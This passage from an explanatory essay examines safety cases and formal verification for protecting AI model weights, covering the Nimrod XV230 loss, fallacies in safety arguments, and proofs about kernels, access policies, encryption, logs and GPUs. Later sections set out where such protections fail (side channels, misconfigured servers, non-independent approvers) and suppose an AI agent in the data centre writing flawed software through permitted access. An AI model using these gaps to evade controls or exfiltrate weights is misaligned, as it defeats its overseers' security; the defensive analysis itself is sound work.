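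To get more consistent estimates for the individual claims, Barrett and colleagues propose a variation on the Delphi method, which collects estimates from a panel of experts, using language models in place of the experts. This makes the exercise easier for outsiders to repeat, but the models could repeatedly arrive at the same wrong number. They conclude that numerical confidence is hard to justify, although trying to estimate it can improve a safety case by showing which doubts matter most.

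### The dispute over numerical confidence

Graydon and Holloway (2016) make a broader objection in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. The two NASA researchers examined 12 published methods. According to Rushby (2017), they altered the examples that the methods' inventors had used and found that the methods could then produce implausible results. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

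Averaging the confidence in the ten leaves of the transfer claim, for example, looks reasonable but fails in this way. If nine leaves are at 99% and the inspection of the cables is at 1%, the average is about 89%, even though the claim needs all ten leaves and there is almost certainly an unguarded cable. The product method gives less than 1%.

One reply is that regulators already make decisions that require some measure of confidence. Rushby points out that the aviation standard DO-178C has 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical level that has any. Presumably the shorter list gives less confidence, and it would be useful to know how much less. Graydon and Holloway's findings don't remove the need for a measure, but they show that a bad one could be worse than none.

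In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) reply by giving the numbers a smaller role. They assess confidence by whether the logic is sound, how probable the claims are, how well the case survives attempts to refute it, and what risks remain. Whoever writes the case has to establish soundness before calculating any probabilities. In the cable example, the failed inspection would break the argument before anyone calculated the average. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend using the calculations mainly for less critical systems and treating absolute values with caution. The first recommendation is awkward for frontier AI, because people most want the numbers for the most dangerous systems.

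Other researchers have tried to fix the arithmetic. One approach uses only elementary bounds, such as the sum of doubts, chosen to suit how the sub-claims depend on each other. Its developers showed that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples don't affect it. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses subjective logic, which keeps belief, disbelief and uncertainty separate. Two inspectors might both put the chance of a hidden cable at 50%, one after finding equally strong evidence for and against it, the other without having looked. Subjective logic can record that the second has no evidence, so the developer can see that an inspection would be worthwhile.

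Better arithmetic addresses the objection that a method can turn sensible inputs into a silly result, but it doesn't help if the inputs are guesses, as they are for the transfer claim. Some conclusions can hold even if the guesses are bad. The advice to look for other routes is fairly safe, because the doubt about the proof's soundness would have to be 50 times as large to match the doubt about other routes. The total of 0.081 is much more sensitive to the guesses, since doubling the one about other routes would raise it to 0.131.

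## How safety cases have failed in past certification

Adding up the doubts about a claim works only if someone has listed them honestly and investigated each one. In one well-documented failure, a safety case listed the hazard that later killed 14 people, but nobody had assessed it properly.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod MR2 was a British reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled from a tanker over Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, describes what followed in a speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). Within 90 seconds of the end of refuelling, the crew received two almost simultaneous warnings, including one of a fire in the bomb bay. The pilots turned towards Kandahar airfield, but six minutes after the first fire warning the aircraft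 exploded at about 3,000 feet, killing everyone on board.

The executive summary of Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot air duct. The fire started in a bay that the crew couldn't reach and that had no fire suppression system. Manufacturers had created the danger by fitting the original duct in about 1969, a second hot duct in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

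British rules introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had already begun in April 2001. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* (London Review of Books). The defence company BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod carried out the third. Another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser.

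BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a fire caused by hot ducts, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards remained. The ministry's team approved the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved it without reading any of them. The team then assessed the remaining hazards itself and classified H73 as "tolerable". In November 2004, about four months before the safety case was complete, a hot duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which the Review says should have been a "wake up call".

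QinetiQ's approval had zero weight by Bloomfield and Rushby's measure of evidence, because an adviser who hadn't read the reports would presumably have approved them whether BAE had dealt with every hazard or none. Anyone who saw only the signature couldn't have known that the adviser hadn't read the reports.

Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning implies that such a record alone justifies only even odds of another 30 years without a disaster. Even odds are too optimistic for the Nimrod, because it didn't have the permanent refuelling equipment for about its first 20 years, and the air force used the fleet much more heavily from the late 1990s.

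### What the Nimrod Review recommended

Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted almost all of them. In December 2009 the defence secretary told MPs about plans for a new military aviation authority, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). The Review had called for an independent body because financial targets had taken priority over airworthiness during years of cuts and reorganisation.

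The Review also criticised military safety cases in general. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists a dozen shortcomings. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote huge documents, partly to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones and described old aircraft as they were originally designed, ignoring decades of wear. Hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base knew its safety case existed, although the engineers there knew the aircraft best.

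Some of these complaints had already come up in the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. One witness, a former railway inspector, said auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened on the ground. They seldom asked whether the safety case was any good.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted the ministry to write them itself, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted each type of aircraft to have a single concise document that would stay in use throughout the aircraft's life. He proposed calling it a "risk case" to remind authors to manage risk rather than assume safety. Feakins and colleagues point out that the ministry has since reviewed and rejected risk cases, although some writers on frontier AI now recommend them.

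### Fallacies in published safety arguments

The Nimrod safety case might have been unusually bad. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for faulty reasoning in more ordinary examples. They found eight public safety arguments and chose three they could follow without specialist knowledge. Two researchers independently read each argument and marked every step that seemed fallacious, then agreed on which marks were justified.

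| Safety argument | Part reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Total, counting shared finds once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Burying radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 2, after A withdrew one |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The most common fallacy was to support a claim with evidence about something else. The claim in the first argument was that there was good evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of its four premises were only that somebody had specified parts of the training, but a bad training programme can also be specified in detail.

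Both reviewers objected to the reasoning about European airspace as a whole. One version of the argument divided the airspace into regions and inferred that the whole was safe if each region was. It didn't consider handovers of aircraft between controllers in neighbouring regions. Checking separately that no complete copy of a model's weights leaves by network or by disk is the same kind of mistake, because part of the weights could leave by each route.

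The sample is too small to show how common such fallacies are, and both air traffic arguments were preliminary. The count of 29 also overstates the number of different mistakes, because 15 were instances of the same bad inference. Greenwell and colleagues judged only the arguments, so they don't claim that the airspace or the waste store was unsafe. They found the waste argument the most convincing.

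The two reviewers agreed on only eight of the 45 fallacies in the table's last column, partly because reviewer A stopped marking the repeated inference after a few instances. But that doesn't explain their low agreement on the whole-airspace argument, where they shared only four of 14. Reviewer A found ten fallacies there, including four of the eight that B found, so A may have been catching about half of the total. If so, there were about 20, and both reviewers missed about six. This estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small, and it is probably too low because both reviewers would tend to notice the most obvious mistakes.

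Greenwell and colleagues listed 33 fallacies for reviewers to look for. They left out errors in purely deductive logic because a computer can check deductive arguments. They also assumed that people writing safety cases wouldn't deliberately deceive, which seems optimistic given what happened at BAE's handover meetings.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem lies in the task of writing a safety case, which she defines in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) as an argument for why a system is safe. People who set out to argue for a conclusion tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence against it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms resemble the main problems Haddon-Cave found with the Nimrod.

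A regulator might correct the bias, but could also adopt it. In a 2014 debate on a system safety mailing list, the safety researcher Andrew Rae attributed to Leveson the view that regulators who read a safety case come to think like its authors. Leveson (2014) argued in the same debate that a company following a required process cannot choose what to show a regulator.

Leveson's alternative is to look for hazards while engineers can still change the design, and to turn each hazard into a requirement. Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020) reports her warning, from a talk, that using hazard analysis to prove a system safe is futile. For the data centre, designers would start by asking how weights could get out. They might then think of the crash that resets `sent`, and require the gateway to store the count on disk. A safety case author who starts from the claim that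 the limit works has less reason to think about crashes.

Peter Wilkinson, who helped to develop the British offshore safety case regime, replied to Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts that confirmation bias is a problem, but says British and Australian offshore regulators deal with it by rigorously challenging each safety case. He points out that it is just as hard to prove that following a set of rules makes a system safe. Leveson had compared safety cases with the strict rules for American nuclear submarines. Wilkinson doubts that such rules would suit the offshore industry, because many companies run very different kinds of installation, while one navy runs a few classes of submarine. He found no support in the published North Sea data for Leveson's claim that the offshore industry had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases.

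The size of the bias is also in dispute. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without confirmation bias. Ladkin disagreed in a mailing list post, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*. He knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment both to civil aviation authorities and in safety case regimes, and he had seen no systematic bias among the assessors. That is one expert's experience, and an assessor who shared the bias might not notice it. A better test would be to give two groups the same flawed design, ask one to show that it is safe and the other to find hazards, and count the known flaws each group reports.

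Leveson's proposal is good advice for designers, but it doesn't remove the need for a safety case. Once designers stop finding new hazards, somebody still has to decide whether to switch the system on. To justify that decision, they have to explain why the search for hazards was thorough enough, which is an argument for safety.

### Evidence on whether safety cases work

NASA paid for one of the main attempts to find out whether safety cases work. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases, and reviewed methods for evaluating them. A follow-up in 2017 drew on published literature and interviews. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, list the seven claims about the benefits of assurance cases that it identified:

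- They are successful where suitable.
- They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
- They improve the allocation of responsibility.
- They organise information more effectively.
- They address modern certification challenges.
- They offer an efficient route to certification.
- They provide a practical way to establish due diligence.

None of these is a direct claim that accidents become rarer. The first is also hard to test, because one could explain away any failure by deciding afterwards that the case wasn't suitable.

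Habli and colleagues, who research safety cases, describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor. The interviews record what practitioners believe, little of the literature is systematic, and reports of successful projects are "little more than detailed anecdotes". They say the evidence for most other safety activities is no better. Because a safety case takes money and attention from other work, they think researchers should compare it with rival methods instead of asking whether it has any effect.

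A 2003 British literature review, which Wilkinson quotes, found good support for the view that offshore safety cases had improved how hazards were identified and controlled. Some companies had never had their operations examined so systematically before. Views on safety culture were more mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review was about perceived benefits, so it can't show that fewer people died.

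Accident records are little help in judging whether a regulation works, because disasters are so rare. An industry that averages one disaster every 20 years has about a 61% chance of having none in the next ten years, even if a new regulation does nothing.

Another approach is to ask what each safety activity could have revealed. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, Rae suggested supposing that the system *doesn't* have the property it needs, then asking which activity or test would show this. Rae and Rob Alexander later used the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that make people more confident without being able to reveal a problem. QinetiQ's approval is an example. An inspection of the data centre's cables would be another if the inspector checked only the cables marked on the official plan, because even a careful inspector would then miss the extra cable that matters.

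### The defenders' replies

Supporters of safety cases had been complaining about bad ones for years. Tim Kelly, one of the York researchers behind GSN, described seven traps in a 2008 article that Haddon-Cave recommends. They include writing a safety case just to produce a document, never opening it again, making excuses for a design that ought to change, and being dazzled by a large coloured diagram. Haddon-Cave has seen GSN diagrams that were yards long, and warns that a diagram whose top box states that the system is safe can become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

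One reply to Leveson is that nobody should write a safety case after the design is finished. Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, who helped develop CAE, wrote in 2000 that work on the safety case should be part of development and continue for as long as the system is in use. Habli and colleagues therefore reject the criticism that safety cases are written only at the end of development, though they find the concern about confirmation bias credible.

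The Nimrod was already about 30 years old when its safety case was written, so the work couldn't have started during development. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid thought it was counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case that should have been written decades earlier. They wanted work on such cases to focus on finding hazards, checking how well they were controlled and identifying where more work was needed. The conclusion should then be that the risks are under control, since no system is absolutely safe.

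The defenders also want independent people to attack the case. Bishop says British nuclear regulators expect checks, separate from the supplier's, that could in principle disprove the claim that a system is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby's countercase and recorded defeaters serve a similar purpose. In practice, this brings the defenders close to Leveson's position, since a team trying to show how model weights could escape is searching for hazards.

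The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, but independence only helps if reviewers read the material, have time to investigate and can stop the project. Greenwell and colleagues' results also suggest that one good reviewer isn't enough.

A contributor to the mailing list discussion *Measurement + Control* thinks that writing down the reasons for believing a system is safe helps to counter confirmation bias. But they regret how often people write the argument retrospectively, and admit that the reply "But that's not proper use of safety cases" becomes weaker each time it is used. Defenders of safety cases have described convincingly what a good one looks like, but they have much less evidence that a regulator can get companies with deadlines to write one.

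### What proof would have changed

A proof would not have addressed the fire hazard on the Nimrod, because a theorem about fuel reaching a hot duct is useful only after someone has recognised that this can happen and taken it seriously. Leveson has long argued that most software-related accidents also come from flawed requirements.

A much simpler automatic check might have helped. If a program had blocked the safety case from being marked complete while any hazard was open, BAE would have found it harder to hide the unfinished 40%. But H73 would have passed as soon as the ministry's team entered "tolerable", because the program could only check that there was an entry.

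Formal logic would catch some of the fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues found. A proof checker, given a formal version of the argument about training, would have rejected the step from "somebody specified the training" to "the training is valid" until someone added the missing premise as a side claim. Formal logic also requires each term to have one meaning throughout. But the premises could still be false, and readers might understand a term differently from its formal definition.

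Proof can also prevent mistakes about how parts combine, but only if it covers all the parts together. Suppose the data centre adds a second ordinary link, with its own copy of the daily-limit program. The proof still holds for each copy, but two billion bytes can now leave every day, and two terabytes would take 1,000 days to leak instead of 2,000. A proof about the total would fail once somebody added the second link to the mathematical model. If nobody added it, the developer would be relying on a model without showing that it matches the real system, which is another mistake on Greenwell and colleagues' list. Proofs are always about models, so each additional proof in a safety case is another chance to make this mistake.

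Formal verification only partly protects a safety case from confirmation bias. A proof checker will reject a false theorem however badly the developer wants to release a model, whereas most reviewers can be swayed. But the developer can still choose theorems that are easy to prove. One remedy is to let the team writing the countercase choose some of the properties to be proved. The developer would then find it much harder to leave a failed proof out of the safety case.

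Proofs written by AI could make the paperwork problem worse. Haddon-Cave complains of documents padded to give them a "thud factor", and the 180 million lines of proof from Anthropic and Theorem's project would have one too. A proof checker does go through every line, which QinetiQ didn't do with BAE's reports. But it doesn't check the safety case's claim about what the theorem means for the risk, and a busy reviewer may assume that such an impressive proof supports that claim.

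Proofs are easier to keep up to date than documents, because agents can redo them after every update to the gateway. But the other things the safety case covers also change, and a developer who updates only the proofs would repeat the mistake of describing an old aircraft as it was designed rather than as it is now.

The greatest danger is probably that a proof makes people less careful about everything else, as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying did. In the invented figures for the transfer claim, a developer who does both the proof and the six-month search for other routes is left with a total doubt of about 0.036. If the proof reassured the developer enough to cancel the search, the total would be 0.081. Doing only the search would leave it at about 0.305, so the developer should do both.

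## Proofs about the software and hardware around the model

The gateway is only one of the protections against theft of the weights. The server's operating system decides which programs can read the weights, other software encrypts them and checks who may request a transfer, and all of this software runs on chips. The software and hardware are better suited to proof than the model is, because people build them to follow exact rules, such as "only the program that runs the model may read this part of memory".

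The need for better evidence has also grown. Anthropic says that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software. *AI is making software harder to secure*, a blog post by Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification, argues for proof partly because it exposes hidden assumptions. Anyone who writes a specification has to name every user and program that the system trusts.

### Operating systems and isolation

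A kernel isolates two programs if neither can change the other's data or find out what it is. The second condition is harder to define. One standard definition, called noninterference, compares two runs of the system that differ only in a secret, such as the value of one weight. If another program would observe the same things in both runs, whatever the two values are, it can't learn anything about the secret.

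This property supports the claim that a thief who takes over a minor program on a server, such as one that records temperatures, can't use it to read the weights. seL4 has proofs of both conditions, apart from the gaps already described, such as timing. But data-centre servers usually run Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code, compared with about 8,700 in seL4, and nobody has a comparable proof for it. One compromise is to run Linux on top of seL4 and keep the transfer service's signing key in a separate compartment that Linux can't reach. The weights are harder to separate from Linux, because the software that controls the graphics processors (GPUs) normally runs there.

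GPUs are a weak point in the evidence. A model's weights sit in GPU memory while it answers requests, and one GPU may serve many customers at once. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) introduces Keystone, a project that aims to build software with machine-checked guarantees for serving language models. Its members include researchers at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, and one of its main concerns is failures of isolation between customers who share a GPU. ARIA, a British government research funder, is funding the project and wants production-grade components, not just demonstrations. Keystone has only recently begun, so as of 2026 isolation on a shared GPU is still a goal that safety cases cannot cite as proven.

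### Access control

An access policy is a set of conditions under which the system allows a request. For the transfer service, it might be:

```
allow if (role = engineer and approvals >= 2) or emergency = true
```

The developer wants to show that no transfer goes ahead with fewer than two approvals. A program called a solver can treat the policy as a logical formula and search for a request that the policy allows with `approvals` below 2. Here the solver would find one with no approvals and `emergency` set to true. If the developer removes the emergency exception, the solver can prove that no such request exists.

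Real policies have many more conditions, but a solver doesn't need to try every possible request, because it can rule out huge groups of them with a single logical step.

Policy checks are among the most practical uses of proof today. Kathleen Fisher of the research organisation RAND and Byron Cook of Amazon's cloud business discuss them in *The Great Security Update*, a Cognitive Revolution interview about securing software and AI systems. According to Runtime Verification, Amazon runs automated reasoning on every deployment of its storage service S3. Repeating the check matters because administrators change settings far more often than anyone rewrites a kernel.

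The proof supports the claim that one employee can't authorise a transfer alone. It assumes that the list of engineers is correct and that two approvals come from two people. If one engineer has two accounts, the policy will count that person as two engineers.

### Encrypted storage and transfer

Encrypted weights are useless to a thief without the key if the encryption works. A developer might prove that decrypting an encrypted file always returns the original. This would rule out a bug that could destroy an expensive model, but it would not show that the weights are protected, because a program that does no encryption at all also has this property. A better specification is the published standard for the encryption method, which determines the correct output for every key and message.

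Proofs against such standards are mature. *Report Formal Methods for Security* notes that all major browsers use code from work built with formal-methods tools in parts of their implementation of TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. Verification has also improved the protocol itself. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports that it helped find an attack on a draft of TLS 1.3 that let an adversary impersonate a client, the computer that opens the connection. If the approved destination for the weights were a client, an impostor might receive them instead. The Signal proofs now show that properties of a messaging protocol can be proved for compiled code, at least for a harness.

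Some implementations have also been proved constant-time, meaning that neither the order of the instructions nor the memory addresses they use depend on the key. An attacker who times the program should then learn nothing about the key. The proof assumes that an instruction takes the same time whatever its inputs, but on some processors the time for some instructions varies with the inputs.

Cryptography can also protect the weights from tampering. If the server loads only weights with a valid digital signature, the developer can argue that the model in use is the one that was tested for safety. Keeping the weights secret wouldn't be enough, because someone could alter them without stealing them.

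### Tamper-evident logs

The developer will want a record of every transfer that nobody can quietly rewrite. A common method gives each entry *e*ᵢ a short fingerprint, or hash, which also depends on the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

An auditor outside the data centre keeps a copy of the latest hash, which is computed from the last entry and the previous hash. Suppose an employee alters an old entry but produces a log with the same number of entries and the same final hash. If the two logs differ in their last entry or previous hash, the employee has found two different inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible for a good hash function. Otherwise, the previous hashes match, and we can repeat the argument one entry earlier. Because the logs differ somewhere, we must eventually reach two different inputs with the same hash.

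This argument is short and easy for a proof checker to verify, but it only covers entries that reached the log. If the transfer service can send weights before it writes the entry, a crash between the two steps could leave no record of the transfer. The auditor also has to keep the hash up to date, because an old hash can't reveal changes to entries added after it.

Keeping the log on several servers makes it harder to delete. The Raft protocol can keep the copies consistent, and AI has made real implementations easier to study. In *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (Antithesis, 2026), Padhye and Wayne describe using AI to build formal models of the Raft libraries from etcd and the software company HashiCorp. They check whether each model matches the code using trace validation, which compares recorded runs of the software with the behaviour the model allows. This is a form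 of testing, so it can miss a mismatch that never appears in a recorded run. Raft would also copy a false entry, so the copies can be consistent and still be wrong.

A log supports claims about detecting and investigating a theft. It provides much weaker support for the transfer claim, because that claim is already false by the time an auditor finds an unapproved transfer in the log.

### Compilers and the code that runs the model

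For ordinary processors, a developer can use a verified compiler such as CompCert or prove properties of the compiled program directly. Verification of GPU code is at an earlier stage. Alcides Fonseca lists several recent company announcements in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*. SF-Tensor is writing a formal description in Lean of PTX, a low-level language for NVIDIA's GPUs, so that it can prove GPU programs correct. Harmonic reports that its AI agent fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved a faster version equivalent to the original.

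Proofs of equivalence are useful for AI safety because developers constantly rewrite the code that runs a model to make it faster. If they tested the slow version, they need a reason to believe that the results still apply to the fast one. This inference is a substitution step in Assurance 2.0.

Speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up a language model, shows how a proof can justify such a step. A small, fast model suggests the next word, and the large model is used to check it. Let *q* be the probability that the small model gives a word and *p* the probability that the large model would give it. The program accepts the suggested word with probability *p*/*q*, or always if *p* is greater than *q*. After a rejection, it chooses among the words that the small model suggests too rarely, with probability proportional to *p* − *q*.

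Suppose the only possible words are "yes" and "no". The large model would output "yes" 70% of the time, but the small one proposes each word half the time. The program always accepts "yes", which accounts for 50% of the answers. It accepts "no" with probability 0.3/0.5, or 60%, which accounts for another 30%. In the remaining 20% of cases, it rejects "no" and outputs "yes" instead. The total for "yes" is therefore 70%, exactly as if the large model had run alone.

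The same holds for any number of words. A word comes up as an accepted suggestion with probability min(*p*, *q*), and after a rejection with probability max(0, *p* − *q*). These two probabilities always add up to *p*. *AutoAssumption* (2026), which uses AI to search for better algorithms for running models, gives exact sampling from the large model's distribution as an example of what can be proved in this field. Its example of what can't be proved is the quality of the model's answers, because that depends on statistics of the data that nobody fully understands.

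The calculation also assumes exact arithmetic. GPUs round their results, so adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and a fast version may occasionally output a different word. A developer could try to prove a limit on the difference, but would need a much more detailed model of the GPU. *AutoAssumption* warns that assumptions about a GPU's structure can be stated at several levels of detail or left implicit, so two correct proofs may rest on different assumptions.

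### Chips

Chip designers have a strong reason to use formal verification because they can't easily repair a chip after selling it. In 1994, a fault in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor led to a recall that cost the company $475 million. Designers now routinely use proof tools to check arithmetic circuits and to confirm that an optimised circuit behaves the same as the original. Proofs about a complete server processor or GPU, including how its parts share data, are much further off.

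The chips most relevant to protecting weights have a secure area that even the server's operating system can't read. Proofs about the design of this area could support the claim that an employee who controls the server still can't copy the weights. However, developers may want to put only part of a large model inside it to save time. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports weaknesses in one such approach, which protects the computation with random noise generated in advance.

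A proof about a chip covers its design, not the physical chip installed in the data centre. That chip may leak information through its power use or radio emissions, which the design doesn't describe. The factory could also have made a different circuit from the one in the proof.

### What experts think is worth proving

In June 2026 RAND published a survey of 23 experts on formal methods for this layer. RAND wanted to determine whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on, according to *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a Society Speaks discussion page with the same title as the study. A group of 23 can provide good arguments, but it is too small to give precise ratings. If 15 of them considered a component practical to verify, the share among all such experts could plausibly be from about 45% to 81%, even if RAND had picked the 23 at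 random. Small differences between the ratings of two components would therefore mean little.

In *Expert Survey*, a larger survey on AI reliability and security in general, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate 105 research areas by importance and by tractability, meaning how much progress research is likely to make. It makes sense to ask about these separately because they can differ. For the transfer claim, finding a second cable is very important, but a proof can't do it. Proving that a chain of hashes reveals changes is easy but contributes little.

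People who work on this layer also disagree about the main barrier. Traditionally it has been the effort needed to produce proofs, which ARIA's call for projects treats as a problem that AI can solve, on the grounds that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". *AutoAssumption* lists the need for people to review specifications as a remaining limitation. Making proofs easier to produce could worsen this limitation by giving the same few experts more specifications to read.

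Another barrier is that developers would have to give up some flexibility. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design with as few features as possible, limited outside connections, fixed software and tight control over who can enter. The design uses formal methods for the parts that need the most assurance. These restrictions make proofs more useful, because there is less to prove and less that can change afterwards. They also make the data center unsuitable for most commercial work, so RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

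RAND thinks developers can build such data centres with today's technology. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach the highest of five security levels through work on hardware, software, staff and buildings. The two proposals are compatible because building a data centre for a few restricted uses is easier than protecting all of a country's most valuable AI systems. But a developer shouldn't cite RAND's proposal as evidence that an ordinary data centre is close to the highest security level.

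### Which parts of the transfer claim can be proved

The table shows how far proof could support each of the ten leaves of the argument tree in 2026.

| Leaf | What a proof could cover | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway's source code follows its rule | All of it | The trusted base |
| The specification expresses the rule | Consequences of the specification | Whether people want those consequences |
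| The compiled gateway follows the rule under load | The machine code, and a model of simultaneous requests | The real hardware and devices |
| Every cable and radio link goes through the gateway | Nothing | The whole inspection |
| Only the service can produce its signature | Isolation of the key, and correct signing code | Theft of the key by other means |
| Attackers can't hide weights in customer replies | The daily limit on data | Whether any weights are hidden in it |
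| Disks are unreadable without the keys | Correct encryption code | Whether every disk uses it |
| Nobody can export the keys | The commands that the key hardware accepts | Physical attacks on that hardware |
| One employee can't copy readable weights | The access policy | Employees who work around the software |
| There are no other routes out | Nothing | The whole search |

For the leaf about customer replies, noninterference between the weights and the replies does not hold, because a useful model's replies depend on its weights and the gateway has to let those replies through. A proof can limit how much data that depends on the weights leaves, but the strict version of the claim allows no part of the weights to leave.

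RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights identifies 38 distinct ways to attack them, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report estimates how feasible each would be for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* explains that the 38 fall into nine categories, the first two being running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials. Proof is far better suited to preventing the first. A thief who exploits a memory error makes the software break its rules, and a proof can rule that out. Software that accepts a stolen password is still following its rules, so the same proof would not prevent the theft.

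A proof can also miss a misconfigured server. Suppose the developer proves that the access policy on its main servers requires two approvals, but engineers keep a second copy of the weights on a test server with an older policy. The weights are badly protected even though the theorem is true. A solver could also check the test server's policy, but someone would have to remember that the server holds weights.

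Requiring two approvals helps against a corrupt employee, but less so when the approvers don't judge independently. If each approver wrongly accepts one bad request in 100 and they judge independently, both will accept about one in 10,000. If the second approver copies the first half the time, both will accept about one in 200. The solver's proof is the same in both cases, because it shows only that the system received two approvals. The developer would need other evidence that approvers look carefully, such as a record of how many deliberately suspicious test requests they refuse.

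Physical access and side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing and power use, weaken several leaves at once. Someone who spends an hour alone with a server might attack its key hardware, add a device or remove a disk. The proofs assume that nobody does this, so locks, cameras and guards are part of their supporting evidence. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, a forum post that favours using proof to harden infrastructure, compares the defence to Swiss cheese because it still has holes even if one module is solid. That is a good reason to add layers, but two layers of proved software may share a hole if both assume that the server room is secure.

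### Harm through permitted actions

A proved boundary limits what software permits, but it provides no evidence about harm done through permitted actions. For example, an authorised engineer could use the transfer service to send the weights to another of the developer's sites, where security is poor. If a thief then stole the weights from that site, every proof would still hold and the transfer claim would still be true.

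The same applies to an AI agent that works inside the data centre. Isolation can stop it from reading the signing key, and access control can stop it from changing the gateway. But if its job is to write software for the developer, it needs permission to do so, and that permission also lets it write flawed software. The developer could require a proof for each program the agent writes, which would catch flaws that violate the specification but not flaws that the specification doesn't cover.

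Narrower permissions reduce the danger but make the model less useful. To serve customers, a data centre has to send out replies, and it has to let the model choose their words. The gateway checks where a message came from and how long it is. If the model gives a customer instructions for making a weapon, the gateway will release them as long as the day's total stays under a billion bytes.

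## Proofs about the model's own behaviour

The gateway can't detect instructions for making a weapon, so a developer might want to prove that the model never produces them. Researchers can already prove that small networks never produce certain outputs, and in principle the same methods work for any network whose weights they have.

### Checking a tiny network by hand

Neural network verification starts with a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. A program called a verifier searches for either a proof that no input in the set produces a forbidden output or a counterexample, which is an input that does. For the photograph of a stop sign mentioned earlier, the inputs might be all images that differ from it by at most 1/255 of full brightness in each pixel, and the forbidden outputs would be all labels except "stop sign".

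Suppose two meters measure the traffic on the data centre's outgoing link, and a tiny network compares their readings *a* and *b*, which are always between 0 and 1. It has two neurons:

*h*₁ = max(0, *a* − *b*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *b* − *a*)

Its output is *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂. The function max(0, *z*), called ReLU, is common in real networks too. We want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method is to work out the range of each quantity, layer by layer:

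1. Both *a* − *b* and *b* − *a* are between −1 and 1.
2. Both *h*₁ and *h*₂ are therefore between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum *y* is therefore between 0 and 2.

This bound is true but too loose to rule out an output above 1.5. It allows both neurons to output 1 at once, which can't happen because at least one of them is always zero. The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the problem into two cases. If *a* is at least *b*, then *h*₂ is 0 and *y* is *a* − *b*. If *b* is larger, then *h*₁ is 0 and *y* is *b* − *a*. In both cases *y* is at most 1, which proves the property.

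A better verifier doesn't need to split this problem, because it bounds each neuron with a straight line instead of a fixed range. The difference *z* = *a* − *b* is between −1 and 1, and in that range max(0, *z*) is at most (1 + *z*)/2. Applying this bound to *z* and −*z* gives *h*₁ ≤ (1 + *z*)/2 and *h*₂ ≤ (1 − *z*)/2. The *z* cancels when we add them, so *y* is at most 1.

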